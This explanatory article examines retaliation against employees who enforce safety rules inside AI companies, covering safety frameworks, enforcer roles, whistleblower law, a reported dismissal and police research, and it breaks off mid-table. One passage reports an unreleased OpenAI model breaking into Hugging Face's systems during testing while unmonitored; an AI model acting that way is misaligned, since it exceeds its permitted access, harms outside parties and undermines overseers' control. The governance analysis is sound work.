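# Retaliation against people who enforce safety rules inside AI companies

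## Who enforces safety rules inside an AI company

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), write their own safety policies, which are rules for testing, releasing, securing and using those models. They also employ people to apply these policies to colleagues, products and sometimes executives. Because the company these people check also controls their pay and promotion, they are open to retaliation, meaning harm suffered for enforcing a rule or raising a concern. How vulnerable they are depends a good deal on what the rules require and how much power each role carries.

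### What a safety policy contains

AI companies put most of their rules about severe dangers in long public documents that they call frameworks or scaling policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve of them. A typical document covers how the company looks for dangerous abilities in a model, what level of ability triggers extra protection, what that protection is, and who decides.

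Companies adopt these safety policies voluntarily and can rewrite them. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such a policy and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues found it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

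A release rule sets conditions for putting a model into use. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may not release a model that reaches "High" capability in a field such as biology or cybersecurity until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the higher "Critical" level, safeguards are also required during development. OpenAI applied this rule on 1 September 2026, when it designated a model called Astra as its first at the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*). The rule's wording may change, because OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

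Usage rules govern what people may do with a product. OpenAI prohibits using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. When it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it cited that prohibition as one of the ways it would handle the risk instead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a rule on handling information inside the company. Every three to six months, Anthropic writes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models. It must share the full text with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who hold regular clearance. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to the full text. Anthropic explained the change by the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. The number of readers matters for enforcement because employees who have read the full report can object if the public version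 hides too much. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July text, version 3.4, as current on 2 December.

### The enforcing roles and their powers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reviews the test results for each major model and recommends whether to release it. The group can ask for more testing or find the safeguards inadequate, and it makes the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under OpenAI's safety framework. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and may do so without the group, which in OpenAI's wording has no ability to "filibuster". The same leadership appoints the group's chair and members. Members serve one-year terms, and while OpenAI has no stated procedure for removing one early, leadership can decline to reappoint them. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic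 risk official steps down abruptly* reports that a spokesperson identified Sandhini Agarwal as chair at the time of the framework's 2025 revision, but the post rotates.

The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team behind this process, Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

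The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the advisory group and can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, and the full board can reverse management's decisions (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's published decision rules do not cover who picks or removes the committee's members. As directors, the members have an unusual duty to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. This duty was one of the conditions on which the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, considers it the most important.

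At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the company's scaling policy. The officer approves development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out, receives reports of violations, and interprets the text where it is unclear. The chief executive and the officer together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the release plans that follow from it. Since a release needs both approvals, the officer appears able to block it. But Anthropic does not specify what happens when the two disagree, who appoints the officer, or who can remove them. If the chief executive can remove the officer, the requirement for a second approval is a much weaker check than it appears.

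The policy does not name the person who holds the post. An undated article about the policy's first year, on the website AI Productivity, identified the holder as Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. It is unclear whether Kaplan still held the post in late 2026.

Anthropic's board normally learns of these decisions after they are made. But the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must both approve going ahead when the company justifies it largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger other developers already create. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned stock-market listing, the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, and the co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz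 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

Security staff come closer to having the power to block things day to day. Anthropic (2026) describes plans from October 2024 under which the security team reviews infrastructure changes, and nobody can access the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without a stated justification and an employee's approval. Anthropic called the plans non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to meet new legal requirements, likewise lists approval by several parties and detailed logging among its protections for weights.

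Security chiefs also answer to people above them. Anthropic planned an Executive Risk Council, with executive sponsors, to oversee its security programmes. Neither company says in these documents who appoints the head of security or who can dismiss them. It is also unsettled whether the controls bind the most senior executives. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate AI research, controls should prevent even a company's chief executive from getting round the rules on internal use, but it lists this among its industry-wide recommendations, which it does not promise to meet alone.

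Product-policy teams, which write usage rules and judge products against them, have the weakest formal standing. Neither OpenAI's decision rules nor Anthropic's governance commitments give them a vote on releases or specify who appoints and removes their heads. OpenAI lists who may propose changes to its governance framework: the heads of safety systems and of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel, executive leadership and the Safety Advisory Group. The list does not include a head of product policy. On paper, such a team can advise on a colleague's product before launch, but any stronger power depends on what executives allow.

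Most other developers publish less. In the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a roughly similar role. It was often unclear who held a veto. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may well have a strong risk officer without having documented the role. The comparison also predates the 2026 documents.

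### Who counts as an internal enforcer

An internal enforcer is an employee whose job includes applying safety policy to colleagues, products or executives. This excludes company directors, outside assessors (independent organisations that a company lets examine its models, records or practices) and Anthropic's trustees. They may check the company, but no manager there sets their salary. Enforcement does not have to be a full-time duty, but it must be part of the job, so volunteers do not count. Nor does someone who only drafts rules. An internal enforcer does not need the power to forbid anything, so an employee on OpenAI's advisory group qualifies even though the group can only make recommendations.

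Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes the Three Lines Model, a way of organizing risk management that is common in finance. Product teams are responsible for the risks they create. A second group supports those teams but also monitors and challenges them, while internal audit is separate from both and reports to the board. People who enforce safety rules inside AI companies mostly belong in the second group. Their position is awkward because they need the cooperation of people they may have to refuse.

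Three neighbouring figures are easy to confuse with the enforcer. A whistleblower discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation, whatever their job. A safety researcher studies how models fail and how to make them safer, and may never apply a rule to anyone. An internal critic is an employee who argues against what the company is doing, with no duty to do so and perhaps no rule to point to. One person can be several of these at once. An enforcer who tells the board about a violation is also a whistleblower, and if telling the board is part of the job, the disclosure is a duty report as well. (Whether the law protects a duty report is a separate matter, and often the answer is no.)

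A head of product policy whose job includes checking launches against the usage rules is an internal enforcer, and objecting that a planned product would break a rule is enforcement. If the product breaks no rule and the policy head objects only because it seems like a bad idea, they are acting as a critic. The difference matters in a later dispute because the company can more easily describe a critic's objection as a disagreement about strategy.

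A researcher who reports a failed test is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether testing is part of their job. At OpenAI, models covered by the Preparedness Framework go through set evaluations before deployment, and the advisory group receives a report of the results. A researcher whose job is to run those evaluations and report failures is applying a testing rule to a product, and so counts as an enforcer making a duty report. A colleague who happens to find the same failure during unrelated work is a safety researcher rather than an enforcer, and becomes a whistleblower by telling someone who can act.

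An engineer who complains about another team is not normally an enforcer. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework, and Anthropic accepts anonymous reports and promises to protect those who make them from retaliation. An engineer who reports danger or rule-breaking is a whistleblower, while one who complains about sloppy code or missed deadlines is at most a critic. But if the company has assigned the engineer to review the other team's changes for security, the engineer is an enforcer, because raising such complaints is part of the job.

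### Why the position is weak

The enforcer's difficulty can be set out as an argument with three premises.

1. **Enforcers impose costs on colleagues.** A refusal or an extra round of tests delays somebody's launch. OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing they need, and the company paused about two weeks of training in the summer of 2026, as Constantin reported. Anthropic concedes that work on its safety goals takes "sacrifices" from several parts of the company and can cut against immediate commercial priorities.
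2. **The benefits are spread widely and are hard to see.** They go to the public and to the company as a whole, and when a rule works, nothing happens. One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, by its chief scientist's account, it had underestimated what the model could do. An employee who had insisted on monitoring beforehand would have had a bill to show for it and no break-in to point to.
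3. **Those who bear the costs influence the enforcer's career.** The leadership that wants a model released also appoints OpenAI's advisory group, decides who stays on it and controls the money for carrying out the framework.

The people with a reason to resent an enforcer therefore often have the means to retaliate, while most of the people who benefit do not know the enforcer exists. These incentives are a reason to expect pressure on enforcers, but they cannot establish that any particular dismissal was a punishment.

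The premises also hold more firmly for some people than for others. Executives sometimes choose to delay releases themselves. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). An enforcer who wants what the chief executive wants is in little danger of retaliation, so such a pause is a poor test of the enforcer's independence. The third premise is weaker for a co-founder such as Kaplan than for a salaried policy manager. A co-founder is hard to dismiss but also helps control the company whose releases the scaling officer must approve, so protection from retaliation and independence from the business do not always go together.

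Pressure on enforcers takes several forms. Peer sanctions are punishments by colleagues who have no formal authority over the enforcer, such as shunning, ridicule or refusal to cooperate. Informal exemptions are unwritten practices of excusing certain people or projects from a rule, which leave the enforcer unable to apply it to powerful people. Career retaliation includes dismissal and harm to the enforcer's pay, duties, chances of promotion or later job prospects.

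## When a dismissal or demotion counts as retaliation

An AI company may dismiss an internal enforcer for reasons unrelated to enforcement. Companies cut whole teams, managers fall out with subordinates, and enforcers sometimes do bad work or break rules themselves. A claim of retaliation therefore has three parts: a person enforced a rule or raised a concern, they suffered a harm, and the first caused the second. The first two are usually easy to establish, so most disputes are about causation.

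American courts have argued at length over that causal link, often under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX), which protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud or breaches of securities law. The harms it covers are dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats, harassment and any other worse treatment at work. Few complaints about AI safety would fall under SOX, but Congress has written the same causation test into a series of laws for industries where public welfare depends on people speaking up.

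### Tests of causation

The stricter of the two main tests requires the employee's objection to be a "but-for" cause of her dismissal, which means the claim fails if the company would have dismissed her anyway. The objection need not be the only cause. If a manager would have tolerated either a missed deadline or an objection alone, but dismissed an employee for the two together, both are but-for causes. Since a 2013 Supreme Court ruling, employees who claim retaliation for complaining about discrimination have had to prove but-for cause. The Employer Handbook contrasts SOX with the stricter tests for retaliation over complaints about discrimination or pay, or over taking leave.

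Under SOX, the employee has to show only that the report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. Justice Samuel Alito described this as a reason for the decision, though not necessarily the main one, according to *SOX whistleblowers need not prove retaliatory intent* (Sherry, 2024). A factor can contribute without being a but-for cause, that is, even if the dismissal would have happened without it. For example, if a manager dismisses someone because of both a poor performance review and a blocked launch, the blocked launch contributed even if the review alone would have been enough.

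SOX handles such cases in two steps. First, the employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The employer is then liable unless it shows with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the report. This second step is the but-for question again, but the employer has the burden of proof and must meet a higher standard.

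Which side carries the burden of proof can decide a case. Suppose jurors are sure that an employee's objection contributed to her dismissal, but see a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. If she has to prove but-for cause, she loses, because there is only a 40% chance that the objection made the difference. Under SOX she would probably win, because the company would have to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Courts put no exact number on that standard, but it requires a good deal more than a slightly better than even chance. Congress first adopted this arrangement in 1989 to relieve federal employees of what Sherry quotes as an "excessively heavy burden".

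### Murray v. UBS

The leading case on the SOX test concerns a bank employee whose position resembled an enforcer's. Trevor Murray wrote research at UBS on securities backed by commercial mortgages, and regulations required him to certify that his reports were independent. Two leaders of the trading desk pressed him to make the reports more helpful to their business, according to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). When Murray told his supervisor about the pressure, the supervisor advised him not to alienate the desk and to write what the business wanted. The supervisor had recently given Murray a strong performance review but later recommended removing him from his post. The trading desk declined to take him as a transfer, and UBS fired him in early 2012, about a month after he reported the pressure a second time.

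UBS said it dismissed Murray as part of a large round of job cuts after heavy losses, according to the law firm Proskauer. In 2017 a jury found for Murray and set damages at $903,300, with $653,300 for back pay and $250,000 for other harm. UBS also faced $1.77 million in legal bills, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

A federal appeals court in New York threw out the verdict in 2022 because the trial judge had not told jurors that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024. It held that an employee must prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer was hostile. As an example, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an employer would also break the law by moving a whistleblower to a job without reporting duties to the regulator in the belief that he would be happier there.

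UBS had warned that innocent employers would be held liable for ordinary personnel decisions. The Court answered that the second step already protects them, because an employer is not liable if it would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had made no report.

The reasoning matters for people who enforce safety rules because much of the harm they risk involves no malice. If a company moves a safety reviewer to another team because colleagues are tired of arguing with them, the reviewer has still lost the position for doing the work it required.

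However, the Second Circuit threw out Murray's verdict in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him, and two of the three appeal judges found this too broad. The words "tended to" let jurors consider whether whistleblowing is the kind of thing that gets people fired, instead of whether it got Murray fired. The words "in any way" let them count effects that did not make the dismissal more likely. For example, if an employee has made a report, a company might consult a lawyer before dismissing them. The report would then have affected how the dismissal happened without being a reason for it.

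Other courts may be more generous to employees. The Second Circuit acknowledged that ten other federal appeals courts have used the wording it rejected, though it noted that none had been reviewing jury instructions. One of those courts covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

Murray asked the Supreme Court to settle the wording, and it declined on 24 November 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). A judge ordered a full retrial in February 2026 (Jarvis, *UBS Whistleblower To Get Full Retrial On Long-Running Case*, 2026). Three weeks later, UBS told the court it had reached an agreement in principle with Murray (Bloomberg Law, *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower*, 2026). Murray's case made it easier for other employees to prove retaliation, but after 14 years he had a settlement and no standing verdict that UBS had retaliated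 against him.

### The usual evidence

Managers rarely write down that they are punishing an objection, so employees have to rely on circumstantial evidence, usually starting with who knew about the objection. Murray's jurors sent the judge a note asking whether "UBS" meant only the person with the final say or also people who had contributed informally, even by thinking "I'm not fighting for him". The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew of Murray's report had affected the decision because of it. An analysis on JD Supra reads the 2024 ruling more narrowly, as support for employers who argue that the decision-makers themselves must have consciously acted on the report. Under that reading, it would be harder for someone who enforced safety rules to win a case if colleagues had quietly withdrawn their support because of the report and the executive who approved the dismissal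 didn't know about it.

Timing is the most familiar evidence of retaliation. Federal employees can establish that a disclosure was a contributing factor in a dismissal or demotion by showing only that the official knew of the disclosure and acted within a reasonable time after it. The Second Circuit contrasted that rule with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), which it reads as requiring proof that the whistleblowing actually affected the employer's decision.

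Timing is also weaker evidence for enforcers than for other employees, because objecting is part of their job. If a reviewer objects every month, any dismissal, fair or unfair, will come within a month of an objection. Timing is stronger evidence when the employer's treatment of the reviewer changes abruptly, such as a sudden run of bad reviews after one unusually expensive refusal. Murray's strong review shortly before his removal was evidence of such a change.

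**Shifting explanations** can suggest pretext, meaning that the stated reason for a punishment is not the real one. An employer that cites the budget in March, misconduct in April and "fit" in court needs to explain the changes, because it presumably knew its reason when it acted. But an employer may also say little in public to protect privacy or because a lawyer advised it, and a vague explanation is not the same as a changed one. For example, Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI publicly cited mishandled sensitive information when it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni from its safety team in autumn 2026. Forlini also reports that Korbak says the company told him the reason was how he communicated with an outside assessor, while Wang says it told her the reason was her access to an executive's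 email.

A pretext does not always conceal retaliation, because a manager might invent a reason to hide a personal grudge that has nothing to do with safety. A dismissal or demotion can also be retaliation when the stated reason is genuine, if the employee's objection contributed to the decision. This is why the judge told the jurors that Murray did not have to prove UBS's explanation was a pretext.

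**Comparison with other employees** comes closest to showing whether a company dismissed someone for enforcing a safety rule. If the company says it dismissed an enforcer for missing deadlines, the relevant evidence is how it treated people who missed as many deadlines but never objected to anything. The comparison is more reliable when those people had similar jobs, records and managers.

### What dismissal rates can show

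Comparisons can also cover a whole workforce. Suppose that in one year a company dismisses 3% of the staff who never object and 9% of those who do. Out of 1,000 objectors, it dismisses 90. If objecting made no difference and the objectors were otherwise like their colleagues, we would expect it to dismiss 30. The other 60 dismissals, two thirds of the total, are excess.

That result assumes that objectors would otherwise have lost their jobs at the same 3% rate as their colleagues. Their rate might have been higher, perhaps because they work in teams that the company is shrinking anyway or often quarrel with managers about other things. If the company would have dismissed 6% of them for such reasons, the expected number is 60, and only 30 of the 90 dismissals, or one third, are excess. The result could instead understate the excess if the people who dare to object are mostly strong performers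 whom the company would normally want to keep.

| Rate at which objectors would have lost their jobs anyway | Expected dismissals per 1,000 objectors | Excess dismissals among the 90 | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 80 | 89% |
| 3% | 30 | 60 | 67% |
| 6% | 60 | 30 | 33% |
| 9% | 90 | 0 | 0% |

Researchers can only estimate the figure in the first column, for instance by matching each objector with colleagues who stayed silent but had the same manager and similar reviews before the objection.

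Even a perfect estimate would not prove anything about one person. An investigator who knows that two thirds of the 90 dismissals were excess still cannot tell which 60 they were. The 90 may include someone who stole equipment and someone whose manager sent a furious email about the blocked launch, so the average does not give the chance that any given objector suffered retaliation. A 67% chance would be enough to win a case on the balance of probabilities, but it would have to come from evidence about that person's dismissal.

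The excess also leaves out some of the harm. If fear of a lawsuit led the company to keep ten objectors it would otherwise have dismissed, then objecting caused 70 dismissals and prevented ten, and the excess shows only the difference of 60. It also omits people whom the company would have dismissed anyway but whose objection still counted against them. Under SOX, they would pass the first step and lose at the second.

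Small numbers are another problem, since few companies have 1,000 objectors. In a company with 22, a 9% dismissal rate means two dismissals. If the true rate were 3% and the company never retaliated, there would still be two or more dismissals about 14% of the time.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, as OpenAI's vice president of product policy, led the team behind its usage rules and safeguards. In October 2025 the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would allow sexual conversations with ChatGPT. Beiermeister told colleagues she opposed it, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. She also thought that OpenAI's protections against child-exploitation material were too weak and that it was not doing enough to keep adult content away from teenagers.

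OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The technology site TechSpot reported that the stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague, who had accused her. She told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised there.

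OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely in late March 2026, after two delays and resistance from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding (Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026)). TechSpot reported that a shift of focus to other products was another reason.

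The first two parts of the definition fit. Beiermeister's worry about teenagers getting past the safeguards concerned her own team's work, so it looks like enforcement, while her general opposition to the feature is closer to criticism. Either way she raised a concern, and dismissal is plainly a harm. What remains is the step from "dismissed soon after objecting" to "punished for it", which rests on four premises:

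1. Beiermeister objected to adult mode.
2. OpenAI dismissed her soon afterwards.
3. The people who decided to dismiss her knew that she had objected.
4. When a dismissal follows an objection that closely, the objection is at least part of the reason.

The first premise comes from anonymous sources, but OpenAI's statement does not contradict it. The second roughly holds, because if she objected after Altman's announcement, she was dismissed at most about three months later, though that gap is longer than the one in Murray's case. The third is likely, because people tend to notice when a vice president opposes the chief executive's announced plan. But Landymore and Gizmodo do not report who decided to dismiss her.

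The argument fails because its fourth premise is false as a general claim. Companies also dismiss people over colleagues' complaints, and a company could dismiss someone accused of discrimination even if nobody there cared about adult mode. The premise is especially doubtful for a head of product policy, whose work involves objecting to products.

Evidence about how OpenAI handled the complaint would be far more useful than the dates. The case for retaliation would be much stronger if OpenAI had begun looking into Beiermeister's conduct only after she opposed adult mode, or had let off other executives who faced similar accusations. It would be weaker if the complaint was well documented and OpenAI usually dismisses people for such conduct. If the other employees who resisted adult mode kept their jobs and prospects, opposition alone is probably not why Beiermeister lost hers, although a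 vice president's opposition may have bothered the leadership more.

The decision to shelve the feature shows that other people shared her doubts, but it does not establish whether her dismissal was retaliation. An employee can be right about a product and still lose her job for an unrelated reason.

Showing that the discrimination charge was false would not be enough to prove retaliation either. Landymore points out that Beiermeister had started a mentoring programme for women at OpenAI in early 2025, and hints that political hostility to diversity programmes played a part in her dismissal. If that speculation were true, the stated ground would be a pretext, but the dismissal still might not be retaliation over adult mode. Retaliation is a reasonable suspicion on the public evidence, but nobody has established it.

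### When the enforcer did break a rule

Sometimes the stated reason for a dismissal is true. Suppose a company forbids staff to copy confidential test results onto personal laptops. Ten engineers have done it to work from home, and each got a reminder about the policy. An eleventh employee, who reviews models before release, does the same a month after blocking a launch, and the company dismisses her.

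She broke the rule, but that does not show that the company dismissed her for it. The question under SOX would be what the company would have done to an otherwise identical employee who had not blocked the launch. Its use of reminders for ten other breaches suggests that it would have sent that employee a reminder too. Unless the company can point to a relevant difference in her case, it will struggle to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

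The company may have a good answer. Her files may have been more sensitive than the others', or she may have ignored an earlier warning. The company could also argue that people who police a rule should meet a higher standard than people who merely follow it. That is reasonable if it holds every reviewer to the higher standard, including those who approve everything. The best comparison is therefore another reviewer who copied the same kind of file and had not blocked anything. Or the company may have decided that reminders were not working and that it had to get tougher, in which case it should also fire the next offender.

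How the company found out matters as much as how it responded. Suppose it dismisses everyone it catches, but it searched this reviewer's laptop only because she had blocked the launch. A comparison of known offenders would show equal treatment, but a colleague who had the same files and had never objected would still be employed because her laptop was not searched. The reviewer's objection seems to count as a cause even on the Second Circuit's narrower reading, because the search it prompted made her dismissal more likely in a way that a call to a lawyer does not. The company's best defence would be to show that a routine audit would soon have found the files anyway.

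If the company treats other offenders the same way, the reviewer has no claim, however suspicious the timing. But when nearly everyone breaks a rule, the company can truthfully cite it to dismiss almost anyone, so the question is why it chose this person. Answering that usually requires disciplinary records that only the employer holds. A lawsuit can force the company to produce them, but outsiders who hear only that an enforcer "violated policy" can't compare the dismissal with how the company treated other offenders.

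## How colleagues punish those who enforce rules

Some of the harm to enforcers never appears in a disciplinary record. Engineers take days to answer a reviewer's messages, a team forgets to invite her to its planning meeting, and somebody jokes about her in a group chat. No manager orders any of this, and no single incident would be worth a complaint, but together these incidents can make her job miserable or impossible.

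### Where disagreement ends and punishment begins

A peer sanction differs from honest disagreement in that it targets the person who enforced a rule rather than her decision. An engineer who thinks a reviewer has misread a test result can tell her so bluntly in front of the whole team, then appeal to the chief executive. She may not enjoy it, but a reviewer who never hears such objections will make worse decisions. If he then starts delaying her routine data requests for other projects, he is punishing her for the decision.

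Colleagues also avoid reviewers who are slow, careless or rude, and that is not punishment for enforcing a rule. As with dismissals, a comparison can help identify the motive. If the team is just as cold to a careless reviewer who approves everything, enforcement is probably not the reason.

A manager who tells a team to withhold data from a reviewer is using formal authority, so this is not a peer sanction, even though the reviewer's colleagues carry it out. In practice, formal and peer sanctions often mix. A team may notice that its manager is annoyed with the reviewer and act without being told to. And if a company asks colleagues for feedback before it sets pay, an engineer's grudge can lower the reviewer's salary.

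### What police officers expect from each other

Police forces have long had a problem with officers who keep quiet about colleagues' misconduct. *Police Attitudes Toward Abuse of Authority* (Weisburd, Greenspan and colleagues, 2000) reports telephone interviews with 925 randomly selected American officers from 113 departments. Of these officers, 67.4% agreed that someone who reports a colleague's misconduct is likely to get the cold shoulder from other officers. Just over half said it was not unusual for officers to turn a blind eye to improper conduct.

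Only a quarter of the same officers thought whistleblowing was not worth it, and about 83% rejected the idea that a "code of silence" is an essential part of the trust that good policing needs. Since 67% expected colleagues to shun anyone who broke the code, at least roughly half the officers must have both rejected the code and expected this punishment for breaking it.

There are two plausible explanations for this. Officers may have given the interviewers a respectable answer about their own views and a more candid one about their colleagues. Alternatively, a minority may be enough to shun someone. About 17% endorsed the code, which is one or two people in a squad of ten, and one or two determined people can make a colleague's working life unpleasant if the rest don't intervene.

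The survey measured what officers expected, not how often colleagues actually shunned anyone. Expectation matters most for deterrence, because an officer who wrongly believes that colleagues will shun her may still stay silent.

Expectations also differ widely between workplaces. For *The Measurement of Police Integrity* (2000), Klockars, Kutnjak Ivkovich and colleagues gave 3,235 officers in 30 American agencies the same 11 short scenarios, ranging from an officer who accepts free meals to one who steals a watch from a crime scene. For each scenario, officers rated from 1 to 5 how serious the behaviour was and whether they would report a colleague for it. They also guessed how most officers in their agency would answer. The sample included only agencies that agreed to take part, so the results do not represent American police in general.

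Officers were more willing to report misconduct they considered more serious. The average willingness score was 4.54 for the stolen watch, 1.94 for the free meals and 2.34 for covering up a fellow officer's drunk-driving accident. In 10 of the 11 scenarios, officers thought their colleagues were less willing to report than they were.

The most useful result for understanding peer pressure comes from a comparison of two large city police forces. Agency 2 had a national reputation for integrity, and Agency 23 had a long history of scandal.

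| Scenario | Seriousness, Agency 2 | Seriousness, Agency 23 | Would report, Agency 2 | Would report, Agency 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting free meals | 3.04 | 2.85 | 2.42 | 1.75 |
| Punching a car thief after catching him | 4.45 | 3.49 | 4.02 | 2.53 |
| Keeping the cash from a found wallet | 4.94 | 4.55 | 4.74 | 2.95 |
| Taking a bribe from a speeding driver | 4.94 | 4.78 | 4.67 | 3.02 |

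Officers in both forces thought that taking a bribe was very serious, but they differed widely on whether they would report it. In Agency 23, there was no scenario that most officers said they would report. So people in a workplace can agree that something is wrong and still have a strong norm against reporting it.

Fear of colleagues may not explain the whole gap, because officers in Agency 23 also expected milder discipline for most of the offences. Some may have kept quiet because they thought a report would achieve little. Klockars and colleagues did not ask officers why they would stay silent.

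Norms can also differ within an organisation. *Expanding the measurement of police integrity* (Hickman, Piquero and colleagues, 2016) found that officers' average willingness to report fellow officers varied between police districts, and that features of the organisation and its surroundings helped explain the variation. A reviewer at an AI company might likewise find one product team helpful and another hostile, so it is risky to judge her position from the company's general reputation.

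### Police whose job is to investigate police

These surveys are about ordinary officers who report a colleague. The closest police equivalents of an internal enforcer are internal-affairs officers and others whose job is to investigate police, and the research on them is mostly about how they see themselves. Aogán Mulcahy's 1995 article on American internal-affairs officers is titled *"Headhunter" or "Real Cop"?*, and "headhunter" is an insult other officers use for them. For *Police who investigate Police*, Loves (2015) interviewed corruption investigators at civilian review agencies about the stigma of their work. Such studies can show that investigators feel stigmatized and how they cope, but they do not give a rate to compare with the 67.4%.

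It isn't clear whether enforcers are treated better or worse than ordinary officers who report colleagues. Colleagues may feel less betrayed by someone who is only doing her job, and an investigator in a separate unit has other investigators for company. But an investigator reports colleagues every month, while an ordinary officer might do so once in a career.

Loves also discusses the concern that former and seconded police officers stay loyal to the force when they join an oversight agency. An enforcer can therefore go easy on colleagues because she likes them, even when no one has threatened her. AI companies face the same difficulty if they recruit reviewers from the product teams those reviewers will check.

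### Whether rule-breaking spreads

PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* describes related research on whether misconduct passes from one officer to another. The behavioural economists Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart used four years of records on about 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police. Because badly behaved officers might choose to work together, the researchers looked at what happened when officers moved between groups and their peers changed. They estimated that a 10% increase in peers' past misconduct raised an officer's later misconduct by 8%.

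However, Simpson and Kirk, in *Is police misconduct contagious?*, found no evidence of contagion in Dallas. They identified which officers had worked together from records of joint responses to more than 1.1 million emergency calls. The two studies defined peers differently, and policing in London and Dallas differs in many ways, so both results could be right.

Both studies are about ordinary officers' misconduct, and neither measured how officers treated people who enforced the rules. Misconduct could spread just because newcomers see it and conclude it is normal. Still, if it does spread, an enforcer who doesn't act on one violation may later face more colleagues with something to lose from her work.

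### An experiment in which people could hit back

Laboratory experiments can separate fear of colleagues from other reasons for keeping quiet more easily than surveys can, because the experimenter decides whether retaliation is possible and keeps everything else the same.

Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, put students into groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens per round, worth real money. Each student chose how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so it earned the group 1.6 tokens but cost its contributor 0.6. A player's payoff was

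20 − (own contribution) + 0.4 × (total contributions).

If all four players contribute all their tokens, each ends up with 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But if a free rider keeps all 20 tokens while the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each.

After seeing the contributions, players could pay to punish each other. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's income from that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three points cost 4, and ten cost 30. In the main treatment, players then learned who had punished them and could punish those people back at the same prices.

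Suppose one of the three contributors gives the free rider three points. She pays 4 tokens, and he loses 30% of his 44, or 13.2. If he can hit back and gives her three points in return, she also loses 30% of her 24, or 7.2, which nearly triples her total cost to 11.2.

Each treatment lasted ten rounds. These are the average contributions, out of 20, when groups stayed together throughout:

| Rules | All ten rounds | Last round |
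|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 3.54 | 0.07 |
| Punishment, with the chance to hit back | 8.37 | 2.71 |
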